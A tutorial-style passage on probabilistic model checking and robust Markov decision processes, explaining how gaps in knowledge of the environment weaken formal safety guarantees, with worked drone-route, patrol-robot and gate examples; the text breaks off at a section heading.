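# State-based verification when the environment is not fully known

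## What state-based verification checks and what it takes as given

State-based verification is a family of methods for proving that a system has a certain property or finding out how it can fail. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and transitions between them, writes the property in a formal language, and runs a program that explores the states to check whether the property holds. The best-known method is model checking. Katoen (2007), in *Lecture #1 of Model Checking*, describes it as an automated technique that takes a finite-state model and a formal property as inputs, and traces it to work by Emerson and Clarke in 1981.

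*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the probabilistic branch of model checking to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct and needed to compute the probability that a program satisfies a formula. Engineers have since applied the technique to airbag systems, pacemaker designs and spacecraft, using tools such as PRISM and Storm. More recently, they have also used it to generate controllers. In one sea trial, policies computed this way for underwater vehicles that collect sensor data outperformed policies designed by hand.

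### States, transitions and a counterexample

A state records everything about a system that affects what it can do next, and a transition is a single step from one state to another. In a small example from Katoen, three programs run side by side and share a number x, which starts at 0. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third sets x back to 0 when it equals 200. Anyone who reads the programs one at a time will probably conclude that x always stays between 0 and 200.

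The model checker SPIN stored 12,609 states and found a run that violates the property. There are that many states because each one includes the point each program has reached as well as the value of x, and a program can pause between its test and its action. In the failing run, x reaches 200 and the second program checks that x is above 0. Before the second program subtracts 1, the third program resets x to 0. The second program then subtracts 1, and x becomes −1. Such a run is called a counterexample. Katoen repairs the programs by making each test and the action after it one indivisible step.

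Both answers depend on an assumption about when the computer can switch between programs. The first model allows a switch at any moment, while the repaired model rules one out between the test and the action. If the real machine allowed a switch there, the proof for the repaired model would still be valid, but it would not apply to that machine.

### The environment as an input

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property φ. In later slides, Seshia phrased the problem as "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where || means that the system and environment run together. The output is yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample.

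A later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* uses an automatic emergency brake as its example. The system S consists of the braking controller, the car and a camera whose images go through a neural network. The environment E contains the driver, the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the objects on the road. Roughly, the property φ requires the moving car to keep a safe distance from the other vehicles, pedestrians and objects.

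The program combines S with the behaviours in E and looks for a violation among the combinations. It never compares E with an actual road. If E has no pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, no explored state has one either, and the program can answer yes for a car that would hit her. Katoen states the general rule that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system". He therefore calls testing an essential complement, because a test runs on the product itself.

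The assumption that the environment is known is fairly safe for much traditional software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that has been mathematically proven correct, and notes that such correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine model. Robot designers, however, only partly know their robots' surroundings.

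One traditional remedy, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, is to model the environment E as a process that may do any of a range of things, including some that never happen in reality. A system that passes the check with this model would also pass in the real environment, provided that the range includes every real behaviour. This is of little use for a drone in wind. If the model allows a gust strong enough to bring the drone down at any time, without giving its probability, then every route through the wind could end in a crash and no controller passes the check. The model needs probabilities to distinguish a gust that comes once in 500 crossings from one that comes every second time.

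### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard probabilistic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions, some or all of which are available in each state. For each state s and available action a, its transition function P gives a probability distribution over next states. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′.

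The model leaves the choice of action open. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, either from the current state alone (a memoryless policy) or from the history so far. Applying a policy to the model induces a Markov chain, a process in which each state has a single distribution over successor states. For a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. For a policy that uses the history, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build the chain from histories, so two visits to the same MDP state can count as different states of the chain.

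The question about S and E can be put in these terms. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes MDPs as typically modelling an agent that acts against a stochastic environment. The policy represents the agent's decisions, and the transition function represents how the environment responds. The transition function also covers faults in the agent's own motors and sensors, because the agent does not control those either.

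State-based verification calculates what follows from a model, but it takes the model's probabilities as given. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A die decides which fruit to pick or whether the raven moves, and on one face the players may choose the fruit themselves. The model has about 22,500 states, and under the best policy the players win with probability 0.6314. The tutorial then fixes that policy and uses the induced chain to calculate the probability that the players pick all the cherries in time. This is 0.773, compared with 0.912 under a policy chosen for picking the cherries. All of these results depend on the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die, which was entered by hand and not checked by rolling a die.

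### Properties

The simplest property is reachability, which means that the run eventually enters one of a set of goal states. In the notation of PRISM, which Storm also accepts, the query is Pmax=? [ F goal ]. F stands for "finally", and Pmax is the highest probability that any policy achieves. A reach-avoid property adds unsafe states. The query Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ] gives the highest probability of avoiding every hazard until the run reaches the goal.

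Both are formulas of temporal logic, a language for statements about how a run unfolds over time. With a few more operators, it can express much longer requirements. G means "always", so G ¬hazard says that the run never enters a hazard. Adding a step bound to F sets a deadline for reaching the target. An example from Parker's Oxford lectures is a robot that must visit zone 1 while avoiding zone 3 and then go on to zone 4. The extra expressive power requires more computing time. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding the best policy for reachability takes polynomial time in the size of the model, while the problem for general temporal-logic formulas is complete for doubly exponential time.

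Whether to compute the maximum or minimum probability depends on who controls the open choices. If the designer controls them, the maximum is the probability that the best controller can achieve. If they represent something outside the designer's control, such as the order in which parallel processes run, the worst-case probability is the useful one. Verification in the strict sense compares the computed probability with a threshold and returns yes or no.

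### Computing the probability of reaching a goal

Value iteration is the usual way to compute these probabilities. Write xₖ(s) for the estimate, after k updates, of the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s. Goal states have the value 1 throughout, and all other states start at 0. Each update then applies the following equation to every state outside the goal:

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′)

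The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. The value of an action is the probability-weighted average of the values of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The estimates rise towards the true maximum. Choosing the best action in each state according to the final estimates gives an optimal policy, and a memoryless policy is enough for reachability.

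Parker works through an example of a robot on a grid of six squares. The values of four squares can be found beforehand from the graph. Two have value 1 because some policy reaches the goal from them with certainty, and two have value 0 because no policy can reach it. The remaining squares are the start and the one to its east. Going east from the start moves the robot to the eastern square with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Going south leads to a square of value 1 with probability 0.4, to a square of value 0 with probability 0.5, and to the eastern square with probability 0.1. From the eastern square, the best action is equally likely to lead to a square of value 1 or a square of value 0.

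| Update | Start, going east | Start, going south | Value of start | Value of eastern square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.484 | 0.45 | 0.484 | 0.5 |

In the second update, going east is worth 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.46. The value of the start state rises towards 0.5, the solution of x = 0.4x + 0.6 · 0.5. The robot should go south if it has one move left and east if it has more, so a policy for a deadline has to depend on the number of moves left.

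The values only approach their limit, so a tool has to stop iterating at some point. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from one millionth to 0.1, the computed probability of winning the fruit game fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. Tighter precision fixes this kind of error, but it can't correct a wrong number in P.

### A drone with two routes

For example, a drone might have to deliver a parcel by one of two routes. The windy route has 100 segments, and the operator estimates that the drone crosses each safely with probability 0.998. On the sheltered route, the drone succeeds with probability 0.80, and the operator knows this figure is correct.

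As an MDP, this takes 102 states: the base, the 99 points between segments, "arrived" and "crashed". The base is the only state with a choice of action. The action "sheltered" leads to "arrived" with probability 0.80 and to "crashed" with probability 0.20. The action "windy" starts the chain of segments, and each segment leads onward with probability 0.998 and to "crashed" with probability 0.002. The property is reachability, written Pmax=? [ F arrived ].

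One segment before the end, the value is 0.998. Two segments before the end it is 0.998², and so on back to the base, where the windy route is worth 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.819. That is more than the sheltered route's 0.80, so the model checker returns 0.819 and a policy that takes the windy route. Under the update rule above, success at the far end spreads back one segment per update, so the windy route's value at the base stays 0 for the first 99 updates, and the sheltered route looks best. A stopping rule that checked only the value at the base would end the computation during those updates and return the wrong route.

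Given its inputs, the final answer is correct. A slightly lower figure than 0.998 would reverse it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The drone's operator doesn't know whether a gust will bring the drone down on this flight, or whether the figure of 0.998 is correct. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system that more data will not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce.

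Badings and colleagues explain the difference with a car. When the same force is applied to it many times, it reaches a slightly different speed each time because of effects too complicated to determine. A probability distribution describes this variation well. The car's mass, however, is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass does not vary between trials, and a better scale would narrow the range. They argue that without information about which values are likelier, there is no logical justification for treating the mass as random.

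Where the line falls depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that cannot be reduced within a chosen modelling framework, and notes that a richer model can often find structure in apparent noise. (Radioactive decay is an exception, because physical law makes its outcome random.) Gusts are noise in a model that records only the drone's position, but some of that noise would become predictable if the model also included the wind speed at take-off. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in agents built on language models, describes a dispute over the error that remains when a class of models is too simple. One school counts this error as aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while another disagrees because a better class of models could.

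Whether data could reduce an uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions, in which all the data come from the first and carry no information about a hidden fact that decides the outcome in the second. More of this data does not reduce the uncertainty about the second region, but a single observation there removes it entirely. The case is deliberately extreme, and if even a small share of the data comes from the second region, the uncertainty does shrink, although the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share. In practice, an operator may learn nothing about the wind on one route from a thousand flights along a more sheltered one.

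An ordinary MDP can express only aleatoric uncertainty. It assumes that the transition probabilities are precisely known, which Suilen and colleagues call a restrictive assumption. The transition function can include the 0.002 chance of a crash on each segment, but not any doubt about that figure. Suppose one operator has seen a single crash in 500 crossings and another has seen 10,000 crashes in five million. Both enter 0.998 into the model and get the same result, 0.819, although the second operator has far more evidence for the estimate.

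## Why incomplete knowledge of the environment weakens the guarantee

### From the model to the real system

When a model checker returns 0.819 for the windy route, the operator wants to conclude something about a real drone in real wind. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The model satisfies the property φ.
2. The real environment behaves as the model does.
3. Therefore the real system satisfies φ.

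The model checker establishes only that the model satisfies φ. Concluding that the real system satisfies φ also requires evidence, such as test flights or physical theory, that the environment matches the model, and the conclusion is no more certain than that evidence.

Many specifications have this form, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assumption/guarantee style. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write it as a formula. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is true of a model m and the data x behind it, from an operational guarantee G, which is true of a real system w in its actual conditions e. An assumption A connects the two:

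(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (A holds for w, e, m and x) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The proof shows only that A implies G. If A is false, the proof gives no reason to believe G, though G may still be true. For example, a drone that actually crossed each segment with probability 0.999 would arrive with probability 0.905, which is higher than the model's figure.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and labelled each by subject, sometimes with several labels. More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned the model, for example how it simplifies the system and where it is accurate. Only 7.1% concerned the environment and other agents, and fewer than 6% concerned human behaviour. They left out research on human interaction, which would probably have raised the share for human behaviour. They also discarded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves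 reasonably", because no observation could disprove them.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark write that perhaps the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI is that traditional software runs on a known machine, while AI operates in surroundings that are only partly known. A verified agent can still behave badly, they write, if the assumptions about its environment are false or if the requirement it meets is a bad one. Their example of a bad requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner clean up as much dirt as possible, which leads it to keep dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Better knowledge of the environment would help with false assumptions, but it would not fix a bad requirement like this one.

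A model can fail to match its environment in at least four ways. It may contain wrong probabilities, rule out transitions that can happen, or lack some states or variables. The environment may also change after the engineer has modelled it.

### Wrong probabilities

Suppose the drone's true probability of crossing a segment is 0.995 instead of 0.998. The windy route then succeeds with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.606, not 0.819, and the drone should have taken the sheltered route, which succeeds with probability 0.80. An error of 0.003 in the probability of crossing one segment causes an error of 0.213 in the probability of completing the route.

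Small errors accumulate over the run. Suppose the model and the real environment start in the same state and follow the same policy, and the probabilities they give to any set of next states never differ by more than ε. Their runs can then be paired so that they separate with probability at most ε at each step, and at most nε over n steps. The probability of any event within those n steps can therefore differ by at most nε. For the drone, this limit is 100 · 0.003 = 0.3, and the actual difference is 0.213. On a route of ten segments, the limit would be 0.03. If a property has no deadline, n can grow indefinitely, so nε does not limit the difference.

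The choice of policy can be even more sensitive to errors in the probabilities than the value is. The two routes are equally good when the probability per segment is 0.80^(1/100), or about 0.99777, and the operator's estimate is only 0.00023 higher. Badings and colleagues note that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

Choosing the action that looks best also makes overestimates more likely to matter. If the true probability of a safe crossing on the windy route is 0.995, the operator will send the drone that way only if the estimate is too high. At that true probability, an operator who watches 500 crossings will see at most one crash about 29% of the time, and will then estimate the probability of a safe crossing at 0.998 or more.

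### Wrong structure

Consider a robot that patrols a building. In the model, none of its moves leads out of the safe area, so the model checker finds that it stays safe forever with probability 1. This result depends only on the graph, meaning which transitions have a probability above zero. Changing those probabilities would not affect the result as long as they stay above zero, so the guarantee seems unusually reliable.

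But suppose that a transition the model treats as impossible, perhaps through a door that a cleaner sometimes leaves open, has probability 0.0001 at each step. The robot is then still safe after n steps with probability 0.9999ⁿ:

| Steps | Probability that the robot is still safe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |

The probability that the robot stays in the safe area falls towards 0, so it eventually leaves with probability 1. In the model, the probability that it ever leaves is 0, which is the largest possible error.

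Ordinary testing could easily miss the open door. About 90% of 1,000-step tests would end without the robot leaving, and the engineer would need about 30,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it leave.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) pay special attention to this kind of error in *Alignment Monitoring*. In a Markov chain, a run that enters a set of safe states with no way out stays safe indefinitely. If someone observes the real system leaving such a set, the safety guarantee may no longer hold. By contrast, one crash on the windy route is compatible with a probability of 0.998.

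A model can also contain a transition that does not exist in the real environment. If the robot's only way to its charging station leads through a permanently locked door, the model may give a probability of 1 for reaching the station when the true probability is 0.

### Missing states and variables

In the patrol example, the engineer could correct the model by changing a zero to 0.0001. Sometimes the model has no such entry to correct. Seshia and colleagues argue that, for an autonomous vehicle in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to define all the variables needed to model the environment, let alone all its possible behaviours.

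An engineer may not know how many other road users a car will meet. If each can be in any of 50 positions, a model with two others needs 2,500 arrangements and a model with three needs 125,000. The smaller model has no state for a third car entering the street, so a proof about that model does not cover what happens after one does. The engineer can set a high maximum, but the proof then depends on the actual number of road users never exceeding it.

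A missing variable can also distort the states that the model does have. Suppose that the drone crosses each segment with probability 1 on calm days and 0.996 on windy days, and that half of all days are windy. The long-run average is 0.998 per segment, so even a very large dataset would support the operator's figure. The model then gives an arrival probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.819, but the true probability is 0.835, the average of 1 on calm days and 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 0.670 on windy days. Because the model omits wind, the operator also misses a better policy. If the sheltered route succeeds with probability 0.80 in all weather, an operator who checks the wind can take the windy route on calm days and the sheltered route on windy days, and the drone arrives with probability 0.90.

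The model is wrong here because it has a single distribution over next states for each position and action. The actual distribution also depends on the wind, which stays the same from one segment to the next.

An engineer who knows about the wind can add it to the model. Aspects of the environment that nobody anticipates at design time are much harder to deal with. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls these "unknown unknowns" and points out that designers cannot model them and have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

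### An environment that changes

A model of the environment that is accurate at the time of the proof may later become inaccurate. Leahy and colleagues list three situations in which this kind of uncertainty is especially serious: the system operates in a different setting from the one its designers had in mind, the environment changes over time, or the system itself changes the environment. For example, an autonomous car that always gives way might change how other people drive, if they learn that they can safely cut in front of it.

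Collecting more data under the old conditions does not help. If autumn winds reduce the true value to 0.995, data from five million summer crossings will only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

Systems that perceive their surroundings through cameras are particularly vulnerable to changes in their environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes a fundamental gap in proofs that rely on assumptions about perception, since those assumptions may not hold in a new environment. Its method weakens the safety guarantee when the model is probably invalid there.

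Verification can allow for some changes in advance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the operating conditions into scenarios and derives a bound on the probability of error that holds for any order of scenarios and depends on the length of the sequence. This helps when conditions change unpredictably, provided that the scenarios cover every condition and that the condition and the current state together determine how likely each perception error is. The method also treats changes between conditions as abrupt rather than gradual.

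*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) argues that when a robot stays in service, engineers must maintain justified confidence in it during deployment and later development as well as at design time.

### Allowing any behaviour

One simple remedy is to assume that the environment can do anything, but if a fatal gust may hit the drone at any time, its guaranteed probability of arrival is 0 under every policy. Even the sheltered route, which the operator knows succeeds with probability 0.80, gets a value of 0. No behavior of the environment can contradict this model, but only because the model omits everything the operator knew.

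This remedy works better when a system has few points of contact with its surroundings. Seshia and colleagues mention device drivers and the protocols that keep copies of data consistent between a computer's memories, both of which have a well-defined interface with the environment. In *Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2010) names a coarse model of the environment as one reason software verification reached industry within about 15 years.

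The same slides describe a case where a coarse model fails even for ordinary software. An engineer may want to prove that a car's braking software always actuates the brakes within one millisecond. Whether it does depends on the processor, its memory, the operating system and the other programs running. If the model lets a memory access take any length of time, no deadline can be proved. A useful timing model could take several person-months to build, even for a simple processor. The amount of environmental detail a proof needs therefore depends on the property being proved as well as on whether the system is software or a robot.

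An overly general environment model also produces false alarms. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) explains that verifying a component for more situations than it will meet can give overly pessimistic results or spurious failures. For a vehicle in city traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. Someone has to decide whether each counterexample could really happen, which requires the knowledge of the environment that the general model was supposed to make unnecessary. A model that allows fewer behaviours, for instance by setting a lower and an upper bound on each probability, can avoid many of these false alarms and overly pessimistic results.

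### Averaging over the possibilities

Another simple remedy is to assign probabilities to what is unknown. Suppose a robot must pass through a gate ten times. The gate is either always open or always closed, and the designer gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The probability that all ten passes succeed is then also 1/2, because they all depend on the same fact.

To fit this into an ordinary MDP without adding a variable for the gate, the designer might average the two cases and let each pass succeed with probability 1/2. The probability of ten successes is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. In the averaged model, whether the gate is open is determined independently at each pass. In almost all runs, the gate is therefore open on some passes and closed on others, which cannot happen with the real gate.

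The averaged model can also overestimate the probability of success. If the robot needs to get through only once and has ten attempts, the model gives a probability of 0.999. The true figure is still 0.5, because a gate that is closed at the first attempt stays closed for the other nine. Averaging therefore can't serve as a cautious approximation, since it is right for a single attempt but may be far too low or far too high for repeated attempts, depending on the property being verified.

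The averaged model can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose that the robot has time for ten attempts at the gate, or for one attempt and a detour that succeeds with probability 0.9. In the averaged model, ten attempts succeed with probability 0.999, while one attempt followed by the detour succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.95. The model checker therefore selects staying at the gate. With the real gate, staying succeeds with probability only 0.5, while trying once and then taking the detour still succeeds with probability 0.95. The first attempt at the real gate shows whether later attempts will succeed, but in the averaged model it provides no information about them.

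To avoid these errors, the designer has to treat the open gate and the closed gate as separate possibilities for the whole run. Even then, the 0.5 figure is only as reliable as the designer's reason for giving each possibility probability 1/2.

### Verifying choices relative to beliefs

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest that it may be practical instead to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids the problem of modelling the real environment. They cite *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013).

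Dennis and colleagues study systems in which a program called a rational agent makes the high-level decisions and a conventional control system moves the machine. The agent stores explicit beliefs, which are statements it treats as true without assigning them probabilities. A typical safety property is □¬bad, where □ means "always", like G in PRISM's notation. They replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They aim to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

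In one example, a robot searches a nine-square grid for a person under the rubble of a building. Its sensor detects a person only in the robot's own square. Whenever the program requests a sensor reading, the model checker tries both possibilities, "person" and "no person". This is a version of allowing the environment any behaviour, and it works here because the properties concern only the robot's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square.

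Neither result implies that the robot finds anyone. If its sensor is broken and always reports "no person", the robot can satisfy both properties by visiting all nine squares, concluding that the area is empty and leaving, even if a person is still under the rubble.

To prove that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues also assume that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in that person's square, that it is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person does not move. With these assumptions, a theorem prover completed the proof automatically. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person might crawl from a square the robot has not yet searched into one it has.

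The argument still assumes that the model matches the environment, but it now states this as explicit assumptions that a reader can question. Making them explicit is one of the method's aims. Dennis and colleagues warn that a detailed model of the world may contain assumptions that even its makers overlook. They also say that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Such guarantees can still be valuable. If an agent replaces a human pilot and engineers already trust the aircraft's controls, the main question may be whether the agent makes the decisions a pilot would make with the same information.

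The assumption about the sensor may be very difficult to prove. For systems that use a neural network for perception, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automatically builds the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies the property. Proving that the outputs meet this assumption is infeasible because the network is too complex and the sensor and random environmental conditions are hard to model, so the method checks the outputs while the system runs. Leahy and colleagues also say it is unclear how to verify that an autonomous system's internal picture of its environment is correct.

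Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues found that only a small share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees concerned perception, even though missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to become unsafe. Dennis returned to the problem with Ferrando and other colleagues in *Recognising assumption violations in autonomous systems verification* (2018). They write that they cannot guarantee that the system behaves well if the environment falls outside the model, and they propose using the same model to check the real environment at run time.

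### Environment modelling as a research problem

Seshia and colleagues list environment modelling as the first of five challenges for verified AI, which they define as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. The challenge is to model the environment in a way that allows provable guarantees even when considerable uncertainty about it remains.

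People are a particularly difficult part of the environment to model. When a car shares control with its driver, a proof about the car needs a model of what the driver will do. Researchers have modelled people as processes that may take any of several actions, or that take each action with a certain probability, but human behaviour varies a great deal. Researchers can also learn a model from recorded driving, but its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features of driving the designer includes.

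Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling as a response. The designer looks for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the system to satisfy φ, instead of trying to describe the whole environment, and the system monitors those assumptions while it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, the assumptions might concern the number of nearby vehicles, their speeds and their drivers' intentions. The weakest sufficient assumptions are ideal because they hold in the widest range of environments. But the system must also be able to monitor the assumptions efficiently, and a human operator may need to understand them, so the designer may have to settle for stronger ones. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues reported that they could extract such assumptions in simple cases and that making the method practical would take more research.

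They also argue that a model learned from data should represent the uncertainty in its parameters, and that verification should take that uncertainty into account. The drone's operator would have to replace the single figure of 0.998 with a description of how far the true value might be from it.

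## Intervals and other sets of transition probabilities

The simplest description of this kind is a range. Suppose the drone's operator says only that the probability of crossing a segment safely lies between 0.995 and 0.999. Each value in the range gives a different MDP, and the model checker has to determine what holds in all of them.

### Robust MDPs, intervals and L1 sets

A robust MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but replaces the transition function P with an uncertain transition set, which contains every transition function the engineer considers possible. Under a given policy, each function in the set gives a probability of reaching the goal, and the policy guarantees the lowest of these. The robust value is the best guarantee that any policy achieves. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imagined opponent, called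 nature, picks the probabilities from the set that are worst for the agent.

In an interval MDP, the engineer gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. The set contains every distribution within these bounds whose probabilities sum to 1. On the windy route, the drone moves on with a probability in [0.995, 0.999] and crashes with a probability in [0.001, 0.005]. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 sometimes rules out part of an interval. Course slides from PRISM give the example of two successors with intervals [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8]. The second probability is at most 0.8, so the first is at least 0.2, and the engineer can trim the intervals to [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] without changing the set.

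An L1 set limits the error of a whole distribution instead. For each state and action, the engineer gives an estimated distribution p̂ and a distance d. The set contains every distribution p for which

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ d

Shifting probability from one successor to another changes two terms of this sum, so nature can shift at most d/2 in total. That can make an L1 set much smaller than the corresponding intervals. Suppose an action has four successors, each with an estimated probability of 0.25. Two are worth 0 and two are worth 1, so the action is worth 0.5. With d = 0.2, nature can shift 0.1 from the good successors to the bad ones, which lowers the value to 0.4. With intervals that let each probability vary by 0.1, nature can raise both bad successors to 0.35 and lower both good ones to 0.15, which lowers the value to 0.3.

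Suilen and colleagues trace these models to interval Markov chains in formal methods and bounded-parameter MDPs in artificial intelligence. "Bounded-parameter MDPs" is an older name for interval MDPs, used by Givan, Leach and Dean (2000). In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the theory of robust MDPs with more general sets of transition probabilities.

### Computing the robust value

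Robust value iteration adds one step to the ordinary update. Write U(s, a) for the set of distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. As before, goal states have the value 1 and all other states start at 0. The update for every state outside the goal is

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) · xₖ(s′)

where the minimum is over all distributions p in U(s, a). The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. The program can therefore find the minimum for each state and action separately. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the optimistic value, which is the best result possible if the probabilities turn out as favourably as the set allows.

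The inner problem is to find the worst distribution in U(s, a), which usually contains infinitely many. For intervals, a short procedure solves it exactly:

1. Give each successor its lower bound.
2. Sort the successors by their current values, from lowest to highest.
3. Distribute the remaining probability in that order, filling each successor up to its upper bound before going on to the next.

Suppose that an action has three successors worth 0, 0.5 and 1, with the intervals shown below. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves a probability of 0.4 to distribute. In the worst case, the successor worth 0 receives 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound. The successor worth 0.5 gets the remaining 0.1, and the successor worth 1 stays at its lower bound. For the best case, the program sorts the successors in the opposite order.

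| Value of successor | Interval | Worst-case probability | Best-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Value of the action** | | **0.45** | **0.75** |

The worst case is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.45. No allowed distribution gives less, because lowering the value would require shifting probability towards a worse successor, and every such shift would break a bound.

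The procedure for an L1 set is similar. It adds d/2 to the probability of the worst successor, or less if the probability would exceed 1, and takes the same amount away from the best successor. If the best successor has too little, the procedure takes the rest from the next best.

The slides from PRISM apply robust value iteration to the robot on a six-square grid, which reaches its goal with probability 0.5 when all the probabilities are exact. Going south from the start now leads to a square of value 1 with probability in [0.39, 0.41], a square of value 0 with probability in [0.49, 0.51], and the eastern square with probability in [0.09, 0.11]. From the eastern square, the best action leads to a square of value 1 or a square of value 0, each with probability in [0.46, 0.54]. Going east from the start still succeeds with probability exactly 0.6.

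| Update | Start, going east | Start, going south | Value of start | Value of eastern square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.4504 | 0.436 | 0.4504 | 0.46 |

The value of the start state rises towards 0.46, so the uncertainty lowers the robot's guaranteed probability by 0.04. It also changes the policy for short deadlines. With two moves left, the optimal policy for exact probabilities goes east, while the robust policy goes south.

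If the intervals are wide enough, the robot should go south even without a deadline. The slides write the intervals in terms of a parameter e, which is 0.04 here. Going east guarantees 0.5 − e and going south guarantees 0.45 − 0.35e, so the robust policy switches from east to south when e exceeds 1/13 (about 0.077). Going east relies entirely on the eastern square, whose probabilities are the least certain, while going south mostly avoids it.

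### Three possible verdicts

With a set of models instead of a single MDP, a comparison with a threshold can have three outcomes instead of two. For the windy route, the lowest probability of arrival is 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606 and the highest is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Every model in the set therefore meets the requirement that the drone arrive with probability at least 0.60, and none meets a threshold of 0.95. A threshold of 0.80 is undecided, because some models meet it and others do not. Better knowledge of the wind might settle that case, but more computing time would not.

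If the route has not been chosen yet, the model checker compares the threshold with the robust and optimistic values of the whole MDP. The robust value is 0.80, from the sheltered route, and the optimistic value is 0.905, from the windy route in the best case. If the operator requires 0.85, the verdict is again undecided. The windy route meets this requirement if the probability per segment is 0.999, but neither route meets it if the probability is 0.995.

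The robust policy takes the sheltered route, whereas the single estimate of 0.998 favoured the windy one:

| True probability per segment | Windy route | Sheltered route | Gain from taking the sheltered route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.606 | 0.80 | 0.194 |
| 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.80 | −0.019 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.80 | −0.105 |

If the operator's original estimate of 0.998 is correct, the robust policy gives up a probability of 0.019, but it avoids a much larger loss if the true figure is at the bottom of the range.

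All of this holds only if the true transition function is in the set. If the autumn winds reduce the probability per segment to 0.99, the drone completes the windy route with probability 0.366, far below the worst case of 0.606 calculated from the set.

### Intervals that include zero

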